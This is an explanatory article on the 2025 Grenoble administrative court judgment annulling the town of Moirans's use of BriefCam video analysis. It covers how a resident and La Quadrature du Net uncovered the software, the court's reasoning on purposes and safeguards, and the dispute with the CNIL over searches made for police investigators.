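# La Quadrature du Net's court case against Moirans over BriefCam video analysis

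## The town, the software and how its use was uncovered

On 24 January 2025, the administrative court in Grenoble annulled a decision by the mayor of Moirans to run a program called BriefCam on footage from the town's surveillance cameras (Tribunal administratif de Grenoble, 2025). It ordered the town to stop using the program immediately.

Moirans is a small town in Isère, the département around Grenoble in south-eastern France. Bastien Le Querrec, who lives there, took the town to court together with La Quadrature du Net, a French association that campaigns and litigates on privacy and digital rights. The association runs Technopolice, a campaign in which local groups document and oppose the surveillance technology that police use in French towns. In *French National Police Use of AI-Powered Video-Surveillance Subject to Criminal Law* (2023), La Quadrature du Net wrote that the campaign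 had been working on municipal police for almost five years. Much of that work concerns algorithmic video surveillance, in which software automatically analyses live or recorded camera images. Before its success against Moirans, the association had won a first court victory in July 2024 over software that analyses sound in the street, according to its activity report for that year (La Quadrature du Net, 2025).

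### The rules a town has to follow

A French town that wants to film its streets needs authorisation from the prefect, who represents the State in each département. A commission chaired by a magistrate gives its opinion first, and the permit lasts five years and can be renewed. *La vidéoprotection « classique »* (2024), a legal summary by the CNIL, sets out the rules. A town may film only for purposes fixed by law, which include protecting public buildings, recording traffic offences, preventing assaults and thefts in exposed places, and catching people who dump rubbish. It may keep images for a month at most, with their date, time and place but no sound. The CNIL notes under the same article that algorithms and facial recognition are not allowed. The prefect's authorisation therefore covers cameras and recordings. The Moirans case was about the separate question of whether a town may use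 software to analyse those recordings.

The CNIL, the French data protection authority, can inspect any camera system in the country, order its operator to comply with the law, and impose penalties.

Two European texts of 27 April 2016 govern the use of personal data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the general one and covers shops, employers and most of what a town hall does. The Law Enforcement Directive covers processing by public authorities to prevent, detect or prosecute crime, which the GDPR expressly excludes. A directive needs a national law to implement it, which in France is Title III of the Data Protection Act of 6 January 1978. The Grenoble court applied the directive and Title III, not the GDPR, to the Moirans software because of what the town used it for.

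The applicants brought an action for annulment (*recours pour excès de pouvoir*), in which a citizen or an association asks an administrative court to strike down a public decision because it breaks the law. Such an action doesn't accuse anyone of an offence or seek damages. It does require a decision to challenge, and Moirans had never put one in writing. The papers that Le Querrec collected mattered mainly because the court later took them as proof that the mayor had made such a decision.

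### What BriefCam does

BriefCam is the product of an Israeli company of the same name, founded in 2007 and owned by Canon since 2018. The software is useful when there is more footage than a team can watch. After the riots of June 2023, gendarmes in one municipality collected about 26,000 hours of it, according to *Usage de logiciels d'analyse vidéo par les services de la police* (Duthe, Girault and colleagues, 2024), a report by three State inspectorates on the national police and the gendarmerie. BriefCam detects and timestamps everything that moves in a recording, so that an operator can search the footage instead of playing it through. It can also superimpose people and vehicles from different moments in a single short clip, a display that the company has patented as Video Synopsis.

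The program has three modules. The town filed a user manual in its defence, and the court quoted the descriptions from it:

- **Review** searches footage. It accepts stored video files as well as video from the platform that manages the cameras, and it offers search across several cameras, "appearance similarity" and facial recognition.
- **Research** turns footage into figures: trends, dashboards, the paths people take through an area and how long they stay.
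- **Respond** sends alerts about critical events, so that staff can react while something is happening.

Moirans told the court that it had never activated Research or Respond. But Review alone lets an operator filter people by sex, height, type of clothing and colour, and by how they move, according to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble. In *Observations à la suite du mémoire de la CNIL*, the last brief he filed as the applicants' lawyer, Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh went through the manual page by page and also listed separate filters for boys, girls, men and women, as well as for speed, direction and loitering. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, found in an English version of the manual that an operator can search a crowd for pink hair.

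The appearance similarity feature lets the operator select a person or vehicle in the footage and search for similar ones, including on other cameras. The operator sets a "tolerance threshold" for how close a match has to be.

In an invented example, someone smashes a bus shelter in the early evening, and a witness remembers a woman in a red jacket. Without software, a municipal police officer would have to play back the footage from every nearby camera for the whole period. With Review, the officer loads the recordings from six cameras, waits while the program processes them, then selects "woman" and "red". The program returns a page of thumbnails, each marked with its time, and clicking on one opens the original footage at that moment. Some results will be wrong, since they may include other women in red or a man the program has classified as a woman. The officer finds the woman by the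 shelter, selects her and searches for similar appearances on all six cameras. With a loose tolerance, the program may still match the jacket when a street lamp makes it look brown, but it will also return more strangers. A stricter setting reduces these false matches but may miss the woman. Sorted by time, the remaining results show where she came from and where she went, without the officer needing her name or a view of her face.

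Police investigators have used it in a similar way. Duthe and colleagues describe a violent assault by a man on a scooter, filmed from too far away for anyone to recognise him. Investigators could see his two-tone T-shirt, which had an unusual design. Over the following days they seized hundreds of hours of the city's footage and ran appearance similarity on it, and almost ten days after the attack the program picked out a man in an identical shirt. Further inquiries in that area led to his arrest. The inspectors also list conditions in which the program works less well, such as night footage and rotating cameras, whose movement disturbs the detection of moving objects.

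Facial recognition is a separate function. An operator loads up to 500 outside photographs, and the program compares the measurements of those faces with the faces in the video. Moirans argued that this function works only with a separate licence. However, Duthe and colleagues found that from November 2018 new versions supplied to the police came with facial recognition switched on, and that only an administrator could turn it off. On 1 January 2024, Canon withdrew the function from copies sold in France. La Quadrature du Net's statement on the ruling, *Justice finally finds Briefcam unlawful*, describes BriefCam as able to find people by their faces. This is accurate about the product, but the court made no finding that Moirans had used it in this way.

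### How Le Querrec found out

Le Querrec came across the name of his own town in the 2020 trade guide of AN2V, the French video surveillance association, which brings together suppliers and users of security technology. AN2V (2023) counted 155 members in December 2021, most of them manufacturers and large installers, and claimed that they included nearly every maker of image analysis software. The guide listed Moirans as a customer of a firm that resold BriefCam. This was only a lead, because a reseller's customer list does not show what a customer bought or whether it ever used the product.

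He followed it up publicly in a Technopolice forum thread titled *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*. He wrote that Moirans had decided to install its cameras after tensions around a Travellers' camp in 2015, and that no council meeting had mentioned automated analysis. On 25 July 2020 he asked the mayor for all administrative documents on the cameras and on the installation of BriefCam, including any contract with the reseller, Nomadys.

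In response, the town hall sent him many documents about the cameras, but it blacked out 52 pages of the technical specifications and every passage on where the cameras stood. He received only the cover page of the maintenance contract. He also received the prefect's 2019 order but not the 2017 one, which lists the sites. The name Nomadys, with which his inquiry had begun, did not appear in any of the documents.

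The legible parts of the specifications showed that the town's tender had asked for software to steer the cameras, store and view the images, and mask parts of the picture. The cameras had to be sharp enough to capture the number plate of a car at 90 km/h, although the document stated that this was not an automatic plate-reading system. Le Querrec thought one reference to functions built into cameras, such as detecting when someone crosses a line, was ambiguous. The specifications did not mention a program that searches footage for people. Years later, the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble read the contract documents and held that BriefCam went beyond the needs the town had set out in the contract.

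BriefCam appeared in the minutes of the works meetings. On 28 August 2018 the contractor, SPIE CityNetworks, was to provide a statement of costs that included "le logiciel d'analyse vidéo Briefcam". The minutes of 20 September listed a demonstration for 17 October. These two entries showed that the town and its contractor were discussing BriefCam some months after the town announced the contract award on 12 April, but not that the town had bought it. The last minutes in the bundle, from 6 November, referred to another meeting in December, so Le Querrec knew that the town held papers it had not sent him.

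Le Querrec took the matter to the CADA, the commission on access to administrative documents, which citizens can turn to when a public body withholds papers. The town then released three more sets of minutes, which finally provided evidence that BriefCam was in use. According to them, it had been in operation since either 15 January or 15 February 2019; Le Querrec could not tell which date was right. He told the CADA that his request was still unsatisfied because he had not received any documents about the software itself.

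The court later cited the mayor's letters to the CADA of 1 December 2020 and 9 May 2021 when it concluded that the town had decided to install BriefCam at the end of 2018. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh also lists a letter of 25 February 2021 in which the mayor refused to hand over the user manual. According to the judgment, Le Querrec made a second document request that same day.

Despite the refusal, the applicants filed an English-language manual as an exhibit. Dylan Kubeny, a student journalist in Nevada, had obtained it under California's public records law, and the EFF had put it online. The town itself later produced a French manual, dated June 2018, in another case before the same court, and the applicants added it to their file.

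### What the town used it for

The prefect's order of 10 April 2017 authorised 55 cameras on 27 sites. A second order, of 4 October 2019, added new purposes and reduced the authorised total to 50. BriefCam analysed the recordings from 38 cameras.

That last figure comes from the CNIL, whose staff inspected Moirans on site on 7 November 2023. Until then the applicants had known that the program was running and what it could do, but had little evidence of its purpose beyond the town's own statements. According to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble's summary of the inspectors' record, the municipal police used BriefCam mainly when someone had dumped rubbish or damaged street furniture, and to recognise number plates. Under an agreement with the State, the town also ran it for the gendarmerie, the national force that polices much of small-town and rural France. The summary does not list terrorism,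 missing children or violent crime, the usual arguments for such software, among the municipal uses. The CNIL later told the court that searches made at the request of investigators could be acceptable, which the applicants disputed.

Le Querrec and La Quadrature du Net had filed the case on 5 August 2021, more than two years before the inspectors arrived. They asked the court to annul the mayor's decision and to order the town to stop using BriefCam, with a penalty of 1,024 euros for each day of delay. Moirans filed its first defence on 13 June 2023, arguing that the court could not hear the case and that the complaints were unfounded. On 21 February 2024 three organisations intervened in support of the applicants: the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights association; the Syndicat de la magistrature, a union of judges and prosecutors; and the Syndicat des avocats de France, a lawyers'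 union. The town also asked the court to reject their interventions and to order each applicant and intervener to pay it 4,000 euros in costs.

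## Why the case could be heard and why the court found the use unlawful

Three judges of the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble heard the case on 20 December 2024 and decided it five weeks later in *M. B... et Association La Quadrature du Net* (2025), no. 2105328. "M. B..." is Le Querrec, since French administrative courts remove private individuals' names from judgments before publishing them. He spoke at the hearing, as did a lawyer for the town. On 2 January 2025 the town sent in another note, which the court did not pass on to the other side.

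The judgment has 22 numbered points, and the judges turn to the lawfulness of BriefCam only at point 17. They first had to address the town's objections to hearing the case, because a French court settles such objections before it considers lawfulness. If it accepts one that defeats the whole claim, it dismisses the case, even if the contested decision is unlawful.

### The town's objections

Moirans argued that there was nothing to annul, because no decision on BriefCam existed.

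At point 2 the court answered that other documents proved the decision: the town's own papers (the mayor's two letters to the CADA and the minutes of the works meetings) and the CNIL's record of its on-site inspection in November 2023. It concluded from them that the town had chosen at the end of 2018 to install and run BriefCam for its own needs, and had deployed it during 2019. French lawyers call this a revealed decision (*décision révélée*), one that an authority never formally wrote down or published but that other documents or conduct show it made. The applicants had also pointed to the user manual in the town's possession and to the reseller's claim that Moirans was a customer, but the court mentioned neither at point 2. The applicants had filed the case before the CNIL's inspection, so their evidence was weaker at the start.

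The court treated the decision as the mayor's, although Le Querrec had found no council meeting that discussed automated analysis. The court's view is consistent with *La vidéoprotection* (Delescluse and Conerardy, 2026), a guide for mayors by two lawyers, which explains that watching the streets by camera falls mainly under the mayor's own police powers.

The court also found that the choice of BriefCam was not just a preparatory step, which could not have been challenged by itself, because no formal decision had ever followed it. The town had based its objection on the lack of paperwork, but on this point that lack weakened its case. The court added that the decision had legal effects on local people, so it could be challenged even if the facial recognition filter was off.

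The town also argued that the applicants should have challenged its works contract with SPIE CityNetworks for the camera system, which it said covered the choice of BriefCam, and that they were too late to do so. Third parties must contest a public contract within two months of the award notice, which Moirans had published on 12 April 2018. By this argument, the deadline passed in mid-June 2018, before BriefCam appeared in any document that Le Querrec obtained. The earliest known mention of the software in the town's papers dates from 28 August.

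At point 3, the court based its answer on the contract rather than on that unfairness. It found that neither the technical specifications nor any other contract document included algorithmic analysis. BriefCam did more than the town had ordered, so the rules on contesting the contract did not apply. The judges also noted that the town itself had argued that the contract did not include analysis software, in order to show that no decision existed. That argument was hard to reconcile with the town's next objection, that only the contract could be challenged.

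Le Querrec had noticed the same gap in 2020. In the forum thread *Briefcam à Moirans (38)*, he worried that a town could quietly end up with BriefCam through an ordinary camera contract. But the vague specifications helped him in court, because the town would have had a much better argument about the deadline if it had named search software in them.

The applicants argued that their action could not be late because the mayor had never published the decision. The court did not discuss this argument separately and went on to consider whether the applicants had standing, meaning a sufficient personal or statutory interest in the decision.

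Le Querrec lives in Moirans and told the court that two cameras at the gendarmerie film his dead-end street. The town did not dispute this. That was enough for the judges to hear the case (point 4), and they did not ask whether BriefCam analysed the footage from those two cameras.

La Quadrature du Net faced a harder test because it works nationally and the decision applied only in Moirans. As a rule, a national association can't challenge a local decision, but the court said at point 5 that it may do so when the decision has implications, particularly for public freedoms, that raise questions going beyond local circumstances. At point 6 it found that the Moirans decision raised such questions of principle, and that they matched the association's statutory aims, which include defending privacy and personal data. The three organisations that had intervened also had a sufficient interest, since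 their statutes commit them to fighting infringements of rights and freedoms (point 7).

### Whether the town processed personal data

Moirans's main defence on the substance was that it did not process personal data when it used BriefCam. If that had been right, the Data Protection Act would not have applied to the software. The town supported the claim with statements from the head of its municipal police and video surveillance service. It argued that only the Review module was left, because facial recognition came under a separate licence and the other two modules were switched off.

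The court first cited definitions from the Law Enforcement Directive. Under Article 3, personal data means any information about an identified or identifiable person, including someone who can be identified indirectly, for instance through physical features. Processing means any operation on such data, including collecting, recording, organising, consulting, using and matching it. The court also quoted recital 18, under which protection should not depend on the technique used, so that nobody can evade the rules by changing technology.

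The court concluded from this, at point 13, that images of a person are personal data if they make it possible to identify that person, regardless of what the town actually does with the software. This rule defeated half of the town's defence, because the footage from Moirans contained identifying information whether or not anyone ever switched on facial recognition.

This is the standard legal view. Delescluse and Conerardy likewise say that camera footage in general is personal data if identifying someone is objectively possible, even if the operator has no wish to do so. They cite a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice of 11 December 2014 on the 1995 directive, the GDPR's predecessor. Their guide applies the GDPR, while the Grenoble court applied the Law Enforcement Directive, but the two texts define personal data in the same way.

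In point 14, the court addressed the other half of the defence, the suggestion that Review alone did not amount to processing. It examined the module's filters, appearance similarity search and adjustable tolerance, and found that these functions organise, use and match the information in the images. All three verbs correspond to items on the directive's list, and the court concluded that BriefCam carried out processing distinct from the collection and recording of the footage.

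The court treated filming and video analysis as separate operations, so Moirans needed a justification for the analysis itself. A camera that films a woman crossing the square collects and records her image. When the program later labels her as a woman in red and links her to footage from other streets, it produces new information. If the law treated both as a single operation, a town could argue that its permission to film also covered the analysis.

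The court still had to decide which data protection rules applied, which depended on what the town used BriefCam for. It relied on the CNIL's inspection record (point 15), which described uses involving dumped rubbish, damaged street furniture, number plates and searches for the gendarmerie. At point 16 it held that these purposes brought the processing under the Law Enforcement Directive and Title III of the Data Protection Act. It did not explain why, but dumping rubbish and vandalising public property are both criminal offences in France, though the first is often a minor one.

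Moirans lost even though its processing fell under Title III of the Act, which sets a looser limit on personal data than the usual rule. Article 4 normally requires an authority to limit the data to what is necessary for its purpose. For processing under Title III, it requires only that the data be "not excessive".

### The missing purposes and safeguards

At point 17 the court quoted three provisions. Under Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, a public authority may interfere with private life only if the law provides for it and it is necessary in a democratic society for a listed aim, such as public safety or preventing crime. Article 4 of the directive and Article 4 of the Act both require that the purposes be specified, explicit and legitimate, and that the data be adequate, relevant and not excessive for those purposes.

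The reasoning that the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble built on them at points 18 and 19 runs as follows:

1. A public authority that collects, keeps and processes personal data interferes with private life. It may do so only for legitimate purposes, and in a way that is adequate and proportionate to them.
2. Systematic, automated analysis of surveillance footage can greatly increase the amount and the precision of the information that an authority gets from it. An authority that carries out such analysis must therefore adopt particular safeguards for private life.
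3. Moirans put BriefCam into use without setting any specified and explicit purpose, and without any safeguard of this kind.
4. The mayor's decision therefore breached Article 8 of the Convention, Article 4 of the directive and Article 4 of the Act.

In the second step, the court derived the duty from all the provisions quoted at point 17 together, although none of them mentions video analysis. It tied the duty to what the software adds to ordinary footage, so this part of the reasoning doesn't cover a town that has cameras but no such software.

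The third step is consistent with point 15, where the court had just described what the town used BriefCam for, because a record of how officers used a program is different from a purpose that the town has set for it. The CNIL's inspectors found out in 2023 how the police had been using BriefCam, but the town had never defined which uses were allowed. Without a stated purpose, a court also has nothing to measure proportionality against. If Moirans had written that it would use BriefCam only to trace people who dump rubbish, a judge could have asked whether that justified a filter for sex, or the analysis of footage from 38 cameras.

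The Grenoble court gave four examples of matters on which safeguards were missing: the types of data the town could process, the geographical area, the duration of the processing and the information given to the public. A town might, for instance, decide which filters its officers may use and on which cameras, set a date for deleting search results, and put up signs telling people about the analysis. The court did not say whether these or any other measures would be adequate.

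Moirans relied on two documents to fill the gap. One was the prefect's authorisation of April 2017, amended in October 2019, months after BriefCam had gone into operation. The court found that the authorisation, even as amended, in no way allowed the town to analyse the images by algorithm, referring back to point 14, where it had distinguished analysis from recording. The usual content of such an order helps explain this finding. According to Delescluse and Conerardy, the prefect lays down precautions about who operates the system and who views the images, and may name the police services that can receive them and for how long. Such an order regulates access to footage but does not settle what software may extract from it.

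The other document was a set of rules on the use of the camera system, which the town had adopted on 22 November 2018. The court set it aside because the town had adopted it before deploying BriefCam and because it contained no provision on algorithmic processing. The second reason is stronger, since a town can write rules for a program before switching it on. Moirans had an opportunity to do so: according to the works minutes, a demonstration of BriefCam was scheduled for 17 October, five weeks before the town adopted the rules.

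La Quadrature du Net described the result in broader terms, telling its supporters that the court considered BriefCam disproportionate and without a basis in law, including in criminal investigations. The judgment gives this some support, because the court quoted the Convention's requirement that the law must provide for any interference, and found that the prefect's authorisation did not cover the analysis. But the court annulled the decision because Moirans had set neither purposes nor safeguards. It did not hold that no French law could ever allow a town to use such software, and it did not weigh BriefCam against a defined purpose and find it excessive. The association's statement, posted on 31 January 2025, also dates the ruling to 30 January, although the judgment is dated 24 January.

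### The orders and the pleas left undecided

The court annulled the mayor's decision and ordered the town to stop using BriefCam as soon as it received the judgment. It refused, without giving a reason, to add the daily penalty of 1,024 euros the applicants had sought. Without a penalty, an applicant who believes a town is ignoring such an order has to return to court to ask for enforcement.

Le Querrec and La Quadrature du Net each asked for 4,096 euros in costs, and the court awarded them 1,000 each. Moirans asked for a total of 20,000 euros from the applicants and interveners but received nothing, because the losing side cannot recover its costs in this way.

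One valid ground is enough to annul a decision, and French administrative courts often stop there. At point 20 the judges said that they had no need to rule on the applicants' other pleas. They therefore left these arguments undecided:

- The town had not carried out a data protection impact assessment or consulted the CNIL before it started.
- No law allowed municipal police to analyse footage by algorithm or to read number plates automatically, particularly in criminal investigations.
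- BriefCam processed biometric data, or at least sensitive data, although the town had not shown the absolute necessity that Article 10 of the directive and Article 88 of the Act require.
- The town had failed to respect people's right to information under Article 104 of the Act and Article 13 of the directive.
- It had also failed to respect their right to object under Article 110 of the Act.

The applicants also argued that the processing was excessive for the aim of helping municipal police use the cameras. The court found a breach of the same articles, but because the processing lacked purposes and safeguards, and it made no separate finding on excess. It also did not answer the interveners' argument that a town has no power at all to run this kind of processing.

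The plea about the impact assessment would have been the simplest of these to check. Delescluse and Conerardy describe the assessment as a study that the GDPR requires a town to complete before it starts a high-risk system. It covers whether the system is necessary and proportionate, what risks it creates for people and how the town will reduce them. Much of this overlaps with what the court found missing in Moirans, so a proper assessment might have led the town to write down a purpose and some safeguards. The CNIL has pursued the same duty in Nice. Its president ordered the city in November 2024 to hand over an assessment of two algorithmic functions, according to a decision by the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court.

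The case had taken almost three and a half years. The average time to judgment at the same court was under ten months in 2025, according to the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble's *Bilan annuel 2025*. In this annual review, the court's president lists the Moirans case among its notable recent decisions.

The town had two months to appeal to the administrative court of appeal in Lyon, and an appeal would not by itself have suspended the order to stop. No public record has come to light of an appeal, or of whether Moirans stopped using BriefCam. La Quadrature du Net still counted the case as a legal victory in its *Activity Report 2025*, published in April 2026.

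## The dispute over searches requested by police and prosecutors

The CNIL sent the court written observations on 2 December 2024, more than three years into the case and days before the planned hearing. The court moved the hearing to 20 December, and the town, the applicants and the CNIL all filed again before then.

The CNIL was not a party to the case but submitted observations. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, who answered them for the applicants, the CNIL thought it "acceptable" for a town to run such software on recorded footage to answer a judicial request (*réquisition judiciaire*). This is a demand for information, such as footage, that a prosecutor or investigating police officer makes during a criminal investigation. Moirans ran BriefCam for the gendarmerie as well as for its own police, so the CNIL's argument might have helped the town defend part of its use of the software.

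### The CNIL's position

The CNIL made its position public on 5 December. The CNIL's *Utilisation de BriefCam et d'autres logiciels d'analyse vidéo par l'État* (2024) covers inspections at eight towns and at the Interior Ministry, whose use of BriefCam the investigative outlet Disclose had reported a year earlier. The inspectors found no town using facial recognition. The CNIL sorted what the towns did into three types of use:

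- Some had software detect likely offences, such as illegal parking or driving the wrong way, or events that seemed abnormal, such as people gathering. Current law prohibits this in principle.
- Some produced statistics, for instance on how many pedestrians, bicycles and lorries passed through an area. A town may do this if it informs the public well enough, which not all of them had done.
- Some searched recordings automatically to answer judicial requests. This is lawful if the town needs the search to answer the request properly and the system is secure enough. Municipal police may not run such searches on their own initiative, because they have no power to conduct criminal investigations.

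The CNIL gave six of the eight towns formal notice to end their breaches, without naming the towns. Moirans was probably one of the six, since the CNIL's observations mentioned a formal notice to the town. But the CNIL did not produce the notice, and Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh objected that neither his clients nor the judges could check its contents.

The CNIL's categories rest on Article 34 of the French Constitution, which leaves the basic guarantees of public freedoms to Parliament. In *Caméras « augmentées » sur la voie publique* (2024), a summary of the law, the CNIL concludes that public bodies need a specific law before they use video analysis in the street for policing. It had already enforced this rule against a town it does not name in July 2024. That town's software alerted the police to wrong-way drivers and to groups above a set size, according to the CNIL's *Tables Informatique &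 Libertés* (2025), a digest of decisions.

The CNIL considers that Article 230-20 of the Code of Criminal Procedure already provides a suitable law for searches of recordings in criminal investigations. The article covers *logiciels de rapprochement judiciaire*, programs that help investigators use and compare information about offenders' methods. In a formal notice to the Interior Ministry, *Décision MED-2024-150 du 15 novembre 2024* (2024), the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, accepted that video analysis could come under the article. The notice also lists the article's safeguards: a magistrate must authorise the software for each case, the case file must mention its use, and the police must send the CNIL a declaration of conformity and an impact assessment beforehand.

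These safeguards were designed for national investigators. The CNIL wrote on 5 December that only officers and agents of the judicial police may use this category of software, but it also accepted that towns may search their recordings to answer requests. It did not explain there how the scheme applies to municipal employees. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the CNIL relied in court on both the rules about judicial requests and Article 230-20. He replied on 16 December that neither was enough.

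### La Quadrature du Net's reply

Article 60-1 of the Code of Criminal Procedure, which applies to offences that have just been committed, lets prosecutors and police require any person or public body to hand over information relevant to an investigation. Articles 77-1-1 and 99-3 contain equivalent rules for other investigations. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh replied that these articles oblige a town only to hand over information. On his reading, gendarmes investigating the smashed bus shelter could demand the evening's footage from all six cameras, but they could not have the town find the woman in the red jacket.

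Duthe and colleagues found that, before seizing footage, investigators sometimes ask municipal camera operators to check whether it shows anything useful, and that some operators use the town's own analysis software to do so. This check saves investigators from collecting recordings from a broken or badly placed camera. The inspectors thought the practice might raise legal questions, and wrote that only the investigator may analyse the images for the case. The services they met said they skip this step in serious or sensitive cases and seize the footage directly.

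The CNIL's position is easiest to defend when the request is narrow. The CNIL gives the example of number plates. If a gendarme asks for footage of one particular car, somebody has to find the car before the town can hand over only that footage. The applicants would answer that the town should hand over the recordings and let the gendarme search them. This would keep the town out of the investigation but give the police more footage of people unconnected to it.

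The reply's second premise is that towns have no criminal investigation powers. The CNIL agrees, which is why it forbids municipal police to search on their own initiative. The two sides differ over whether a town that runs a search for an investigator is helping to answer a request or carrying out part of the investigation. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh classed any search by filters as part of the investigation, whether a person or a program does it.

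He then turned to Article 230-20 and raised two objections. The first was that the article covers software for comparing offenders' methods (*modes opératoires*), whereas BriefCam's filters sort people by how they look and move. He wrote that nothing in BriefCam's manual offers an analysis of how crimes are committed.

In March 2019 the Interior Ministry's legal department examined BriefCam as ordinary personal data processing, without placing it under Article 230-20. It changed its view only in January 2023. Duthe and colleagues describe two interpretations of the article. Under the strict one, the software would have to cross-check pieces of information, which BriefCam does not do. Under the more open one, the software only has to find evidence that helps investigators work with information on offenders' methods. The ministry chose the open interpretation, and the CNIL accepted that it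 was possible.

The objection about who may use the software is stronger. Article 230-20 lists the national police, the gendarmerie and an investigation service under the budget minister, but not towns. Even if BriefCam belongs in this category when a gendarme uses it, a town needs another legal basis to run it.

The applicants also argued that any legal basis had to be clear and foreseeable, and the CNIL had given this argument some support. In its formal notice to the ministry, it asked for an amendment to the 2012 decree on this category of software to be completed quickly, so that the decree would explicitly mention video analysis. The decree could apply to video analysis without naming it, but the request suggests that the existing text was not as clear as it should have been, even for the national police.

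The last premise concerns a transport security bill then before the National Assembly. Its Article 9 would have let the rail operator SNCF and the Paris transport operator RATP use software to analyse recordings, solely to answer judicial requests. The Assembly's law committee had dropped the clause. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh took the proposal as a sign that lawmakers knew no legal basis existed. This is weak evidence, because lawmakers also write clauses to settle doubts about existing law, and this clause concerned transport companies rather than towns.

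A Conseil d'État ruling of 30 April 2024 gives the applicants' side better support. It concerned number plate readers that also photograph the people in the vehicle. As the CNIL summarises the ruling, an authority may not run such readers only to answer possible police requests, because this is neither a specified purpose nor one that the law lists for street cameras. The CNIL could distinguish this from video searches, because a plate reader records every passing car in case the police ask, while a town can wait for a request before it searches its recordings. That distinction would be harder to maintain if the town's software processed all footage in advance. The judgment does not make clear whether Moirans processed its footage in advance or only after a request.

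### Whether searching by appearance is biometric

The dispute was also about whether searching recordings for someone's physical appearance involves biometric data. The CNIL had told the court that it does not. If it does, the rules are much stricter, because the Act then allows such a search only when it is absolutely necessary.

Under the directive and the Act, data is biometric if it results from specific technical processing, relates to a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, and allows or confirms that person's unique identification. The dispute is mainly about the third condition. Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh argued that a person is identified once they can be told apart from everyone else, even if their name is unknown. He pointed out that facial recognition is biometric even when it isn't connected to a database of names. He argued that BriefCam also singles people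 out, using clothing, sex, age and movement, and can then display the selected person separately from the rest of the picture. He cited an article by Robin Médard Inghilterra, a law lecturer in Paris, who reaches the same conclusion about BriefCam's filters. As a fallback, he argued that the data was at least sensitive.

The CNIL's summary of the law on augmented cameras defines biometric recognition as processing whose purpose is to identify or authenticate a person uniquely, as facial recognition does. On this view, a search for a man with a rucksack is not biometric recognition, because it relies on a description of him and does not identify him.

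The applicants' argument is stronger for BriefCam's appearance similarity function than for its filters. A filter for women in red may return a dozen people, so it singles out nobody, and a jacket is not obviously a physical characteristic of its wearer. Appearance similarity is a harder case for the CNIL because it searches for one selected individual. Gendarmerie staff told the CNIL's inspectors that, in use, BriefCam's facial recognition was closer to appearance similarity and even accepted a photograph of someone taken from behind. The CNIL noted that an internal document seemed to contradict them. Even so, the two functions may be less distinct in practice than in law.

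### Did the court contradict the CNIL?

La Quadrature du Net said in its statement on the ruling that the court had contradicted the CNIL "head-on", including on judicial investigations. It called on the CNIL to admit its mistake and penalise local authorities that kept using such software.

The first argument for this broad reading is that the Tribunal administratif de Grenoble ordered Moirans to stop using BriefCam altogether, with no exception for judicial requests. The court had the CNIL's observations and had noted that the town also ran the software for the gendarmerie under an agreement with the State. If helping investigators were enough to make a system lawful, the judges would probably have allowed that use to continue.

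The court also sided with the applicants on which law governs searches made after a judicial request. According to Fitzjean Ó Cobhthaigh, the CNIL had maintained that the GDPR applied. The court instead applied the Law Enforcement Directive, including to the searches for the gendarmerie.

The judges did not mention judicial requests in their reasoning. The lack of purposes and safeguards affected every use of the program, so they did not have to decide whether any particular use could have been lawful under better rules. They did not rule on the arguments about municipal powers and biometric data. They also did not find that each of the gendarmerie's searches had followed a judicial request, and an agreement with the State does not show that one was made in each case.

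The narrow reading therefore fits the judgment better. Moirans lost despite the CNIL's position, and a town can't defend an unregulated system by showing that gendarmes use it too. But the CNIL had said that searches for police and prosecutors were lawful only under certain conditions. The Grenoble court did not decide whether a town could use BriefCam solely for judicial requests, under written rules and with safeguards.

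The disagreement also covers less of what happened in Moirans than La Quadrature du Net's statement implies. The court's account does not mention a judicial request behind any of the municipal police's own uses, such as pursuing people who dump rubbish. If officers ran those searches on their own initiative, they did what the CNIL says municipal police may not do. The CNIL's summary of the law also says that a local authority may not use algorithms on its street cameras to detect dumping unless a law allows it. That example is about detection rather than searching afterwards, but the underlying objection is similar, because being allowed to film people who dump rubbish does not entitle a town to have software look for them. Number plates are less clear-cut, since the CNIL accepts a plate search if investigators have asked for it.

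In October 2024, the deputy Ugo Bernalicis submitted a written question, *Utilisation par l'État et les collectivités de logiciels de surveillance*, asking about the State's use of BriefCam and how many towns had systems of this kind. The Interior Ministry answered on 3 June 2025, after the ruling, and again placed BriefCam under Article 230-20, for police and gendarmerie investigations using recorded footage. It gave no figure for towns and did not discuss whether they could run searches for investigators. It added that the gendarmerie had not yet resumed using BriefCam. The force had suspended its use on 17 November 2023, ten days after the CNIL's inspectors visited Moirans.

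## Using the ruling against other towns

The Grenoble court's order applied only to Moirans, but La Quadrature du Net wrote that people in Saint-Denis, Reims and Brest, which it said had chosen this type of surveillance, could now legitimately demand an immediate stop. The association did not specify which program each city had or how the police used it. It is unclear whether any of the three stopped. To force a city to stop, a resident needs a new court order or action by the CNIL, which the association had urged to penalise authorities that carried on.

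In June 2024, seven months before the ruling, La Quadrature du Net published a model letter in which residents ask their mayor to promise never to install algorithmic video surveillance. The letter cites Montpellier, whose council adopted a resolution against the technology in December 2022 and which the association describes as the first French town to ban it. The request is political. It doesn't cite any article of the Data Protection Act or ask for any documents, and it suits a town that has not yet bought the software better than one that already uses it. For legal arguments, residents can read the briefs from Moirans and Marseille that the association has put online, but they would have to adapt them because its lawyer wrote each one for a particular case.

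### Repeating the Moirans case

Le Querrec sent his first document request in July 2020 and won in January 2025, four and a half years later. About a year of that passed before he and the association went to court. A resident of another town could take the same steps:

1. Find a sign that the town has the software. In Moirans this was a reseller's customer list, but council minutes, tender notices and the town's own publicity may also mention it.
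2. Request the documents: the contract, its technical specifications, minutes of works meetings, the user manual and any rules on using the software. If the town refuses or does not reply within a month, the resident can turn to the CADA.
3. Identify the decision to challenge. If the town runs software that its camera contract does not cover, papers showing the installation can prove a separate, revealed decision.
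4. File an action for annulment. A resident whose street the cameras film is in a good position to show standing.
5. Prove what the software does and which functions the town uses.
6. Check whether the town has set purposes and safeguards for the analysis itself, and not only for the cameras.

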